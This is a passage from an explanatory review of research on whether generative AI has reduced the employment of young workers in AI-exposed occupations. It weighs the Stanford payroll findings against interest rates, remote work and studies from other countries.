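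The researchers tested this idea by having an OpenAI model score ADP's job titles for how much they rely on formal, written knowledge and how much on experience. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on written knowledge. But this pattern was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the share of graduates, so it does not show which of the two explanations is right.

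Splitting occupations by education gives evidence for both sides. In occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment grew in the jobs least exposed to AI and fell in the most exposed ones. A decline in how well graduates are prepared poorly explains that pattern. In occupations where at least 70% have a degree, young people's employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference, as one would expect if something had reduced demand for young graduates in general.

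The data contain few comparisons that could settle the question. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so hardly any of these occupations resemble the graduate jobs in the most exposed fifth. Controlling for education therefore makes the estimate less precise as well as smaller. In the sample of firms since 2021, the standard error more than doubles, and the 95% interval runs from about −21 to +9 points, which includes both zero and the gap of −19.3 found without controls.

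Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without an adjustment for education as the two ends of a range, from −9 to −18 points in their preferred sample. The range fairly shows how much the estimate depends on education. But it leaves out sampling error, and AI's effect could lie outside it if there is another confounder.

### Comparison with the national survey

The American Community Survey is a useful check because it covers all kinds of employers, although its latest figures are for 2024. For 2022 to 2024, it shows a gap of −2.2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, far smaller than the −13.2 points in the payroll data. The researchers first tested whether the survey differs because it includes part-time and self-employed people. Restricting it to full-time employees, like those in the ADP sample, changed the gap only to −1.9 points.

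The two sources agree in some parts of the economy and contradict each other elsewhere. The table shows the percentage change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds between 2022 and 2024, with the gap in percentage points. Rounding accounts for small differences.

| Sector | Survey: least exposed | Survey: most exposed | Survey: gap | Payroll: least exposed | Payroll: most exposed | Payroll: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
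| Professional services, information and finance | +13.3 | −8.0 | −21.3 | +17.0 | −6.1 | −23.1 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | −3.5 | +2.2 | +5.7 | +11.3 | +7.5 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −0.6 | −5.5 | −4.9 | +15.1 | +4.1 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −11.9 | +12.6 | +24.5 | +14.6 | +7.3 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | +7.4 | +6.0 | −1.5 | +12.5 | +4.5 | −8.0 |

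In professional services, information and finance, which include many of the most exposed jobs, the two sources show almost the same gap. The close match is partly luck, because the survey's 95% interval runs from −35 to −7 points. But the interval excludes zero, so the survey independently shows a decline relative to less exposed jobs in this sector. In education, health and public administration, the two sources show gaps with opposite signs.

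In every sector, the survey and the payroll data differ more on the least exposed jobs than on the most exposed ones. The largest difference is in education, health and public administration, where employment of young people in the least exposed jobs, such as cleaners and care aides, fell by 12% in the survey and rose by 15% in the payroll data. Much of the dispute is therefore about how quickly the comparison group grew. The ADP data may overstate that growth because they cover a fixed set of firms, and firms that survive and keep the same payroll provider tend to expand.

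The survey has problems too. In 2024, the Census Bureau changed how it weights responses, and it advises comparing percentages and averages across years where possible, rather than totals. When the researchers counted respondents without weights, the survey's gap among full-time employees widened from −1.9 to −4.2 points. That removes about a fifth of the difference between the survey and the payroll data and leaves most of it unexplained.

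The payroll sample also overrepresents exposed workers. In the sample, 66% of women aged 22 to 25 work in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, compared with about 40% in national surveys. For men, the figures are 51% and about 33%. Even if the 19% figure were right for young exposed workers everywhere, the effect on young people's total employment would be smaller nationally than in the sample.

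In the dashboard's version of the sample, the least exposed fifth of occupations had only 6.4% of workers in November 2022, while the most exposed fifth had 38.3%, because the fifths have equal numbers of occupations, not workers. The bottom fifth's small size is less of a problem for the 19% figure, which uses the three least exposed fifths together, than for comparisons with the bottom fifth alone.

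Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the gap runs in the same direction in both sources but that its size appears specific to ADP. They advise against applying the payroll figure to the whole economy. The payroll gap between the top and bottom fifths had reached about 20.5 points by mid-2026, and the survey cannot yet test the most recent part of the decline.

### Private data and descriptive claims

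The researchers say that their estimates are not causal, although the study's title refers to facts about the "employment effects" of AI. The payroll records can show that young people's employment has fallen behind in exposed occupations at ADP's clients, but not how many jobs young people would have in those occupations without AI.

ADP removes firms' names from the records, so the researchers can't find out which employers use AI and check whether those employers cut hiring more. As a rough substitute, they grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but states where people use Claude heavily may also differ in their industries and wages.

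ADP supplied the data and supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, where the researchers work, as a corporate affiliate. It also sponsors an unrelated research project there and can review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information. These ties make independent checks more valuable, though they don't suggest that ADP influenced the findings.

Outsiders can make only some of those checks. They can ask the researchers for the code and download results for each occupation from the dashboard, which the lab updates every month, but they can't redo the occupation coding without the private records. In the monthly summary *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's chief economist, Richardson, reports that total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 1.3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier.

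## Other explanations for the decline among young workers

Most of the occupations that score high on AI exposure are office jobs. In the three years before ChatGPT's release, employers of office workers moved to remote work, went through a pandemic hiring boom and then faced much higher borrowing costs. Each of these changes could have reduced later hiring of beginners.

### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, consider this the most plausible explanation for the payroll findings. They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to the cost of capital, and these sectors employ about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations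 most exposed to AI, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Both economists work for Google, which has an interest in the answer, but anyone with access to the same job adverts can check their figures.

A hiring freeze shrinks the youngest age group even if employers treat all ages alike. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the number of workers aged 22 to 25 falls from 400 to 300. Each older group stays the same size because it gains as many workers from the group below as age out of it.

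If a general hiring freeze caused the decline, adverts for junior and senior jobs should have fallen together, starting before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Curto Millet found both patterns in 238 million American job adverts. Adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Junior and senior adverts then fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. Employment also fell too early for AI to be a convincing cause, since almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies.

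In February 2026, the Stanford team replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). They argued that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that in the reply's analysis, which adjusts for each firm's overall hiring, the decline becomes statistically visible only in 2024. A start in 2024 would have given employers more time to adopt AI, but the decline may have begun earlier, because a gradual decline becomes statistically visible only some time after it begins.

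Controlling for interest rates hardly changes the gap in the payroll study, but the control is poorly suited to office jobs. It uses estimates of how employment in each occupation responded to interest-rate changes before 2020, and these mostly reflect industries that produce goods. Construction jobs therefore count as highly sensitive, while occupations more exposed to AI tend to score as less sensitive. Comparing occupations with similar scores is a weak test of whether higher rates hurt software companies and banks, a limitation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly acknowledge.

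The later data are better evidence against interest rates as the main cause. Someone who missed out on a job at 22 in 2022 turned 26 in 2026 and left the age group. The effect of a hiring freeze confined to 2022 and 2023 should therefore have been fading from the figures by mid-2026, but the gap was still widening, even though interest rates had stabilised and then fallen. Interest rates may still explain part of the earlier decline. Meng and Chen report that Tucker, using government records, attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy.

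### Remote work

Remote work makes it harder to supervise and train beginners. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback. In their model, each junior takes up some of a senior colleague's time and may later become a senior. Remote work increases the time needed and slows the learning, so juniors become a worse investment. If both kinds of worker are equally costly to recruit, the model implies

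junior share of hires = value of a junior / (value of a junior + value of a senior).

With invented values of 60 for a junior and 90 for a senior, juniors make up 40% of hires. If remote work cuts a junior's value to 45, their share falls to 33%.

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job adverts. The data cover the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They scored each occupation for AI, using the 2023 task ratings, and for remote work, using the share of adverts in 2021 and 2022 that offered it. The two scores have a rank correlation of 0.77.

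When the economists tested the remote-work and AI scores separately, the results were nearly the same. An increase of two standard deviations in either score was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, and about 3 points in the share of adverts asking for no more than three years' experience. When they put both scores in the same regression, the estimate for remote work barely changed, but the estimate for AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

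They also compared firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that had not but were similarly exposed to AI and remote work. The firms that had advertised remote jobs later hired relatively fewer juniors. This is stronger evidence than the occupation scores because it is based on what employers did. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent measure of which firms adopted AI.

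That imbalance may also favour remote work in the main regression. The remote-work score is based on what employers did, while the AI score is based on what raters in 2023 thought a language model could do. When a regression includes two closely related measures, the estimated effect tends to shift towards the more accurate one. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and concluded that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But errors in exposure scores may not be random. In the British study by Henseke and colleagues, the estimate for job adverts after controlling for remote work depended heavily on which AI model had rated the occupations.

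Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford reached a different result with the same remote-work scores. Controlling for those scores narrowed the payroll gap by less than 3 points. The team then followed Lambert and Schindler's specification as closely as it could on the payroll data. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires after accounting for remote work.

They also looked separately at occupations that people cannot do from home. This group includes bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, who are fairly exposed to AI. Even within this group, young people's employment grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. Remote work cannot easily explain this difference.

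Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict. Online profiles and ADP's payrolls cover different workers and employers, and the two studies define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used a seniority rating based on job titles and work histories, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. A 45-year-old starting again in an entry-level job is junior by the first definition but not by the second. If remote work led employers to ask for more experience without hiring fewer people in their early twenties, both results could be right. Applying both definitions to the same records would help resolve the conflict.

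Remote work and AI may be linked explanations rather than rival ones. The Forked Lightning newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into separate tasks and made routine office work machine-readable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that firms which adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If so, Lambert and Schindler's comparison of firms may attribute some of AI's effect to remote work.

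The timing is also hard to determine. The newsletter cites Lambert and Schindler's chart to date the relative fall in junior hiring to early 2022, but they describe the junior share as dipping in 2020 and 2021 and then starting to fall in late 2022. Whether the fall came before ChatGPT depends on which date is right, so a date judged by eye is weak evidence for either side.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

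In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025 to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. The risk is normally 20 to 80% lower in occupations exposed to AI. This advantage grew during the pandemic, began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Most of the rise in risk in exposed occupations came before or soon after ChatGPT's release, and the risk then levelled off. If AI had been putting people out of work, the risk should have kept rising as more employers adopted AI.

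Frank and colleagues also allowed the effect of AI exposure to vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. They then found no significant further change after ChatGPT's release, although the change had looked large without this adjustment. The Stanford control compares occupations that differ in their sensitivity to interest rates, whereas this test uses a single national rate over time. Because that rate rose in 2022 and stayed high, anything else that began around then and lasted could produce a similar result.

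Unemployment claims also miss many recent graduates, who may never have worked long enough to qualify, so the researchers examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT. They also took a smaller share of well-paid jobs, which suggests a weak market for graduates generally. From 2023, graduates entering exposed jobs appeared to have searched longer than their classmates, which seemed to be evidence of AI's effect. But the difference disappeared for the class of 2023 when the researchers gave every class the same 12 months to find a job.

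Frank and colleagues list several possible causes besides interest rates and remote work. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A tax change in 2022 also made American firms spread the cost of software development, including developers' pay, over five years instead of deducting it at once. The researchers present the tax change only as a hypothesis. Neither cause can explain much of the payroll gap, because the gap also appears outside technology firms and computer occupations.

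The payroll data also show an early decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI and compared young workers' employment in each with its level in 2018 and 2019. The figures are approximate.

| Period | Change in the relative position of exposed jobs | Position compared with 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| To mid-2020 | +13 points | +13 |
| Mid-2020 to November 2022 | −13 points | 0 |
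| November 2022 to mid-2026 | −17 points | −17 |

Thirteen points of the 30-point fall since mid-2020 only reversed the pandemic boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have stopped once exposed jobs were back at their old level, and that the remaining 17 points need another explanation.

However, the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. Employment fell 13 points in the roughly 29 months before it. At that pace, it would have fallen about 19 points over the next 43 months, slightly more than the actual 17. Whether AI is needed to explain those 17 points therefore depends on whether the earlier cause would have ended on its own. A pandemic boom would probably have ended by 2022, but a permanent move to remote work might have kept reducing junior hiring.

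The payroll gap kept widening while unemployment risk levelled off. The two can move differently because unemployment claims count people who have lost jobs, whereas the payroll gap comes mainly from people whom employers never hired.

### Past recessions and a market with little hiring

Young people depend on new vacancies, so they suffer early when employers stop hiring. In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), Rodgers and Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" market, in which firms keep their staff but create few openings. They note that young adults' employment rate has fallen relative to that of people in mid-career since April 2023. The St. Louis Fed's *Young Adults and the Softening U.S. Labor Market* finds that young people who are out of school and have no degree are the worst affected. AI is a less obvious cause of their difficulties, since jobs exposed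 to AI more often require a degree.

The St. Louis Fed has also published evidence for AI as a cause. Its *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment rate in the bank's district to "AI job demand", although their employment rate there rose.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same pattern in earlier downturns. They used government records from 21 states to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, both in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI and in all other industries. The table gives changes in employment in log points.

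| Group | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Young gap minus older gap | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

In the recent period, the figure for young workers was −14.3 in exposed industries and 8.2 in others, a gap of −22.5 points. For older workers, the figures were 2.3 and 6.9, a gap of −4.6 points. The difference between the two gaps is −17.8 points, or −17.9 when calculated from the rounded figures. The results for the two earlier periods, before generative AI existed, are almost the same, so a decline concentrated among young workers in exposed jobs is not a distinctive sign of AI.

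The recent period still differs from a recession. Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell in both earlier downturns but seems to have grown slightly this time. The recent gap is also unusual for a period without a recession. In 30 such periods between 2004 and 2019, the gap was typically around +5.5 points, and nearly always between −8.4 and +8.3. Something reduced employment of young workers in exposed industries about as much as a recession would, while employment elsewhere grew.

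Meng and Chen then shuffled the exposure scores among industries to see how often chance would produce so large a gap. The p-value was 0.002 when they shuffled scores across the whole economy, but 0.121 when they shuffled them only within broad sectors. The data therefore can't clearly separate the effect of AI exposure from other things that affected whole sectors, such as finance or information. They also couldn't measure the role of interest rates, because their indicator was weak and pointed in the wrong direction.

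They also found that the balance between hiring and departures depends on whether people who start and leave a job within the same quarter are counted as both a hire and a departure or left out. The total effect of hiring and departures on the gap was −23.7 points either way. Hiring accounts for 4.6 of those points and departures for 19.1 when these short jobs are included, compared with 14.8 and 8.9 when they are left out. The payroll study's finding that reduced hiring drives the decline may be right for ADP's clients, but the government data support it only when the short jobs are left out.

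Meng and Chen's results from the monthly household survey fit the AI explanation better. The gap for young workers was only −1.8 points between November 2022 and June 2025, but −12.7 points from July 2025 to September 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. However, the later gap depends heavily on how the data are weighted. It shrinks to −2.0 points and is no longer statistically significant in a regression that gives equal weight to each combination of occupation, state and month.

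### Which observations separate the explanations

The table compares the main explanations with what economists have observed. "Fits" means the cause could produce the pattern, not that anyone has shown it did.

| Cause | Youngest workers hit hardest | Decline began before ChatGPT | Gap still widening in 2026 | Less hiring rather than more firing | Decline concentrated where AI automates tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
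| AI doing beginners' work | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Higher interest rates | Fits | Fits, from spring 2022 | Fits poorly | Fits | No clear reason |
| Remote work | Fits | Fits | Fits, if firms adjust slowly | Fits | No clear reason |
| End of the pandemic boom | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | No clear reason |
| Weak hiring generally | Fits | Fits, if hiring slowed in 2022 | Fits, while hiring stays weak | Fits | No clear reason |

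The age pattern and the fall in hiring fit every explanation, so neither is evidence for AI in particular, though commentators often cite both. Timing is more useful. AI cannot have caused the part of the decline that came before ChatGPT's release, and neither interest rates nor the end of the pandemic boom can easily explain why the gap was still widening in 2026. Only remote work or a long hiring slump could account for both the early start and the continued widening on its own, and neither obviously explains why the decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks.

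That concentration is the only observation in the table that favours AI over all the other causes, so the weaknesses of the payroll regression behind it, such as the missing control for education, matter a lot. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but it was imprecise and sensitive to earlier trends. A mixture of causes seems more likely than any single one, and AI seems a more plausible contributor after 2023 than before. The payroll data cannot show how much AI contributed.

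## The same question in other data and other countries

The payroll records cover one company's clients in one country. If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, the decline should also appear in the records of other employers, and probably in other countries where people use the same chatbots. Most economists who have looked for this decline compare occupations or industries by exposure score, often using the Stanford team's regression. A few compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not, which is closer to the real question but introduces a different bias.

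### Other American records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records that link workers to their employers, so its results do not depend on which firms use ADP. Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable. The fall occurred mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and the pattern appeared in most sectors.

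This makes it unlikely that the payroll decline is limited to ADP's clients. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Tucker compares industries rather than occupations, so a cleaner at a bank counts as exposed while a programmer at a construction firm may not. Hiring also dropped immediately, although few employers can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks. In the Stanford team's adjusted estimates, the decline is clear only in 2024. Tucker also finds some evidence that trends in employment and hiring had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, and attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

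The rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of people hired can still be lower if employment has fallen. Suppose an industry employs 100 young people and hires 20 each quarter, a rate of 20%. If employment falls to 88 and hiring to 17.6, the rate is 20% again, but the industry hires 12% fewer people.

Atkinson and Yamco, two economists at the Dallas Fed, found a smaller decline in the government's monthly household survey (*Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*). They sorted occupations into thirds by AI exposure, using the 2023 task ratings. The share of 20- to 24-year-olds working in the most exposed third fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. They give no confidence interval, and they average the data over 12 months because the groups are small. People of this age make up about 9% of the labour force, so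 even if everyone affected became unemployed, the national unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.08 percentage points (0.09 × 0.9). Young people entering the labour market had become less likely to find an exposed job straight away, while layoffs had not increased.

Comparisons between occupations miss people who give up on an exposed job and take another kind. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), another Census Bureau paper, avoids this problem by grouping graduates by what they studied, so someone with an exposed degree who ends up working in a shop still counts as exposed. Among graduates of the most exposed subjects, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. So the decline can't be explained only by young people moving to equally good jobs in other occupations. But a slump in hiring by technology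 companies would hurt many of the same graduates, whether or not AI caused it.

### Finland and Norway

Employers in the Nordic countries report wages to the tax authorities every month, so researchers there can study nearly every employee rather than only those whose employers use one payroll company. They can also include firms that open or close.

Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, repeated the Stanford analysis on the Finnish private sector, using data on about 1.29 million workers a month up to September 2025. They used the same task ratings and the same adjustment for each firm's overall hiring. Among workers aged 22 to 30, employment in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to the least exposed fifth, and if anything it rose. Their earlier paper, *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI*, used a different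 method and also found no significant change in jobs or wages in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

The Stanford team's November 2025 version put the American decline at 15 log points after adjusting for each firm's hiring. It is unclear whether the Finnish data rule out that estimate, because Kauhanen and Rouvinen show their results in a chart without printing coefficients or intervals. Their title is therefore more definite than the evidence they report.

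The youngest Finnish group also differs from the American one. More than 90% of Americans who start a bachelor's degree do so right after school, compared with 20% of Finns. Many Finns aged 22 to 25 are therefore still studying, so a drop in hiring of new graduates might appear among 26- to 30-year-olds instead. Employment in that older group did fall after 2022, but by similar amounts in the occupations most and least exposed to AI.

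The Norwegian results are more precise. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector employees from January 2021 to February 2026. It compares the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, again using the 2023 task ratings. The main analysis covers workers aged 21 to 30. A second analysis copies the Stanford design, which covers full-time workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with enough staff of every age. The table shows the average gap since ChatGPT's release, in log points.

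| Workers | Average gap | 95% interval if trends were parallel | 95% interval allowing for earlier swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 21 to 30 | +2.1 | −2.2 to +6.5 | −47.5 to +55.5 |
| Aged 22 to 25, Stanford design | About −3 | −15.0 to +7.9 | −125.7 to +108.6 |

For workers aged 21 to 30, the ordinary interval excludes the American estimate of −15. For those aged 22 to 25, the American estimate is right at the edge of the interval. The Stanford team's revised estimates of −5.3 and −6.8 are well inside it.

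The wider age group makes the Norwegian result harder to interpret because it could dilute an effect on the youngest workers. If 22- to 25-year-olds were 40% of the group and the others were unaffected, a 15-point decline among the youngest would become a decline of 0.4 × 15 = 6 points for the whole group. The Norwegian data exclude a decline that large, but they don't exclude the 2.1-point decline that would result from a 5.3-point decline among the youngest. The American figure is also the gap that had built up by 2025, while the Norwegian figure is an average over 40 months.

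The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. In every age group, statistical tests reject the assumption that more and less exposed occupations were moving in parallel before ChatGPT. Hernæs and Kostøl therefore used a method that allows the departure from parallel trends after ChatGPT to be as large as the largest one before it. Such departures can add up from quarter to quarter, which makes the intervals wide enough to include the American estimate, no effect and a large gain in jobs. Hernæs and Kostøl call the result for ages 21 to 30 "a relatively precise null" in one place and an imprecise zero in another. Without parallel trends, the second description is more accurate.

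The averages also obscure a recent change. In the Stanford design, employment in the most and least exposed jobs moved together until early 2025. The most exposed jobs then fell behind, and by February 2026 the gap was about 35 log points, meaning employment in them was about 30% lower than if the two groups had kept pace. A gap that grows steadily from zero to 35 points over the last ten of 40 months adds only about 4 points to the average. The decline is estimated from a small sample with wide intervals, and the wider age group shows no comparable fall, so it could easily be noise or specific to larger firms.

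Another Norwegian study, *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026), used records from 2015 to March 2025, ending just before this change. It found small negative estimates for young workers that were not statistically significant. One of its methods weights the less exposed occupations so that their combined path matches the earlier path of the exposed ones. When Facius and Iacono repeated this with a false, earlier start date, the estimates for most age groups were larger than with the real date. This suggests at least part of the apparent decline continues an older trend. Iacono told Norwegian SciTech News, in *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, that it is "simply too early to tell" whether things will get worse.

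A single occupation can give a different impression from exposed occupations as a whole. Employment of Norwegian software developers aged 21 to 30 fell by about 18% relative to the population of that age, close to the 20% fall among young American developers. But Hernæs and Kostøl found no such decline across the whole range of exposed occupations, which include office clerks, sales representatives and policy administrators. They found that young workers' employment grew more slowly where people use Claude to automate tasks, especially from the second half of 2025, but the estimated gap was only −1.3 log points, with a standard error of 3.5.

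### Sweden and its outdated job codes

Sweden seems to offer the best support for the American finding. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) used monthly records of all employees from January 2019 to June 2025. It ranked occupations by an index of exposure based on AI's benchmark performance, and compared the most exposed quarter with the other three quarters at the same employer. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the exposed jobs was on average 1.0% lower after ChatGPT's release, with a standard error of 0.2 points. The gap was near zero in 2023, and reached 2.9% in the first half of 2024 and 5.5% by the first half of 2025. Among 26- to 30-year-olds it was 4.9%, while employment of workers over 50 in exposed jobs rose by 1.3%.

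The decline begins just as the occupation data get worse. Lodefalk and colleagues take occupations from an annual register, which they have only through 2023. For 2024 and 2025 they use each worker's most recent code from before then, so a student who worked in a shop in 2023 and became a programmer in 2024 still counts as a shop worker. People with no earlier job often have no code. The share of workers without a code rose from about 10% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

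Suppose an employer always has ten programmers aged 22 to 25. Each year three of them turn 26, and three graduates replace them. If the data still list the graduates under the occupation codes from their student jobs, only seven young programmers appear a year later. The employer appears to have cut 30% of its young programmers, though the real number has not changed. Older workers change occupation less often, so the same error would affect them less, and the result would look like an effect of AI on the young.

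Lodefalk and colleagues argue that outdated codes would make the difference between age groups look smaller, but the example suggests the opposite. They also point out that only 13% of young people who first appeared in the records in 2023 were in the most exposed jobs. This limits the damage from missing codes but not from outdated ones, because the old codes misplace people who start in less exposed jobs and move up later. The Swedish decline may be real, but it won't count as strong support until somebody repeats the analysis with up-to-date codes.

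The team also studied 4.6 million Swedish job adverts. Sweden's central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, which helps to separate the effects of interest rates and AI. After the rate rise, adverts for the most exposed occupations fell by 12.7 log points relative to other adverts. They fell by a further 6.2 points after ChatGPT's release, but this drop was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the fall in adverts owes more to interest rates than to AI. However, the timing depends partly on the exposure score used. When the researchers replaced their index with the 2023 task ratings, more of the drop came after ChatGPT's release.

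### Online profiles and the rest of Europe

Results from different countries are hard to compare because studies use different methods. *Across the Atlantic*, by Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, applies the same method to the United States and the European Union. It uses online professional profiles of people at large firms from January 2021 to October 2025, and defines beginners by job level instead of age. After adjustment for each firm's overall hiring, employment of junior-level staff in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 5.3% in the United States and 4.0% in the EU, relative to the least exposed fifth. For entry-level staff, one step lower, the falls were 3.1% and 3.2%. All four estimates are statistically significant.

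The similarity is striking, but the way Bagnoli and colleagues chose their exposure score is a problem. They scored tasks by the tone of news coverage about AI and weighted each task by its share of the working day. After trying three scores on a sample of 30 large companies, they preferred this one because it put the falls in junior employment in the neatest order. In that trial, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 3.9 points with the usual task ratings, 3.3 points with a time-weighted version of those ratings and 10.5 points with the news-based score.

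They therefore chose the measure partly because it matched the outcome they were studying, which makes the later match less impressive. News coverage may also respond to job losses. If journalists write gloomy articles about AI and customer service because call centres are cutting staff, the score partly measures the cuts. Repeating the comparison with the ordinary task ratings would show how much the result depends on the choice of measure.

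For Britain, Klein Teeselink found lower employment at firms and in occupations exposed to AI, mostly in junior positions. Other researchers quote very different sizes for this effect. Kauhanen and Rouvinen cite a 0.4% reduction in junior positions for each standard deviation of exposure, while Lodefalk and colleagues cite a 5.8% fall in junior roles. The larger figure probably compares highly exposed firms with the rest, so the two need not conflict, but a reader who saw only one would misjudge the size of the effect.

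Bergeaud and colleagues found a fall in permanent hiring of young people in France. This is compatible with little change in employment, because hiring responds faster than the number of people in work. Kauhanen and Rouvinen report that Storm and colleagues found no meaningful job losses on average in Germany, but gains for experts and a higher risk for people without deep knowledge of their field.

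Kauhanen and Rouvinen also describe a Swiss study which found that, after ChatGPT's release, young people searched less for apprenticeships in occupations that demand strong language and cognitive skills. If young people avoid jobs that they expect AI to take over, employment in those jobs can fall even if employers want as many beginners as before. Researchers cannot distinguish this from a fall in demand using only records of who works where.

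### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Exposure scores do not show which employers use AI, so Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger tried to identify them. They combined American résumés and job adverts covering 62 million workers, and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to integrate generative AI into its work. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen, the study found that junior employment at adopters fell by 9 to 10% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. As in the payroll study, the decline came from slower hiring, not layoffs.

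This design's weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. Firms that advertise for AI specialists are probably larger, more technical and more likely to have expanded during the pandemic. Suppose the future adopters increased their junior staff from 100 to 130 during the boom, while other firms went from 100 to 110. If both groups then fall back to 105, junior employment drops by 19% at the adopters and 5% elsewhere. That is a decline of about 15% at the adopters relative to other firms, even though AI had no effect.

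Even similar growth beforehand would not show that AI caused a later drop in junior hiring, because a firm may adopt AI as part of a wider decision. A new chief executive who wants to cut costs might freeze junior hiring and order an AI system in the same month. The AI would then appear to have caused a freeze that would have happened anyway. The randomised experiment that Chandar proposes would avoid this problem.

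The comparison can also hide job losses. If an adopter takes customers from a rival, it may keep most of its junior staff while the rival cuts more of its own. Suppose each starts with 100 juniors, and the adopter ends with 95 and the rival with 85. The adopter then has 12% more juniors than the rival, although the two firms have lost 20 junior jobs between them.

Danish researchers have better information about who uses AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links two surveys of about 25,000 people each to official records of earnings and hours. It covers 11 exposed occupations and compares users with non-users, and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that hadn't. It finds no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, with confidence intervals that exclude effects larger than 2%. Users were more likely to move into better-paid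 occupations, and employers had created new tasks such as checking AI's output.

Denmark also had an overall decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, much like the American one. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplace adoption of AI did not drive it. This is some of the strongest evidence against reading an exposure gap as an effect of AI, because Denmark had the gap but no link between it and actual use.

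The study's comparison of individual workers leaves out people who weren't hired, so only its comparison of workplaces can detect a hiring freeze. Heavy use was also rare. According to Kauhanen and Rouvinen's summary of an earlier version, about 40% of workers had used chatbots for work where employers took no initiative, and 75% where employers encouraged it. Daily use was 6% and 11%, a much smaller gap. If only heavy use replaces beginners, the two kinds of workplace were not very different. The data also end two years after the release, before the American gap most recently widened.

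### The results side by side

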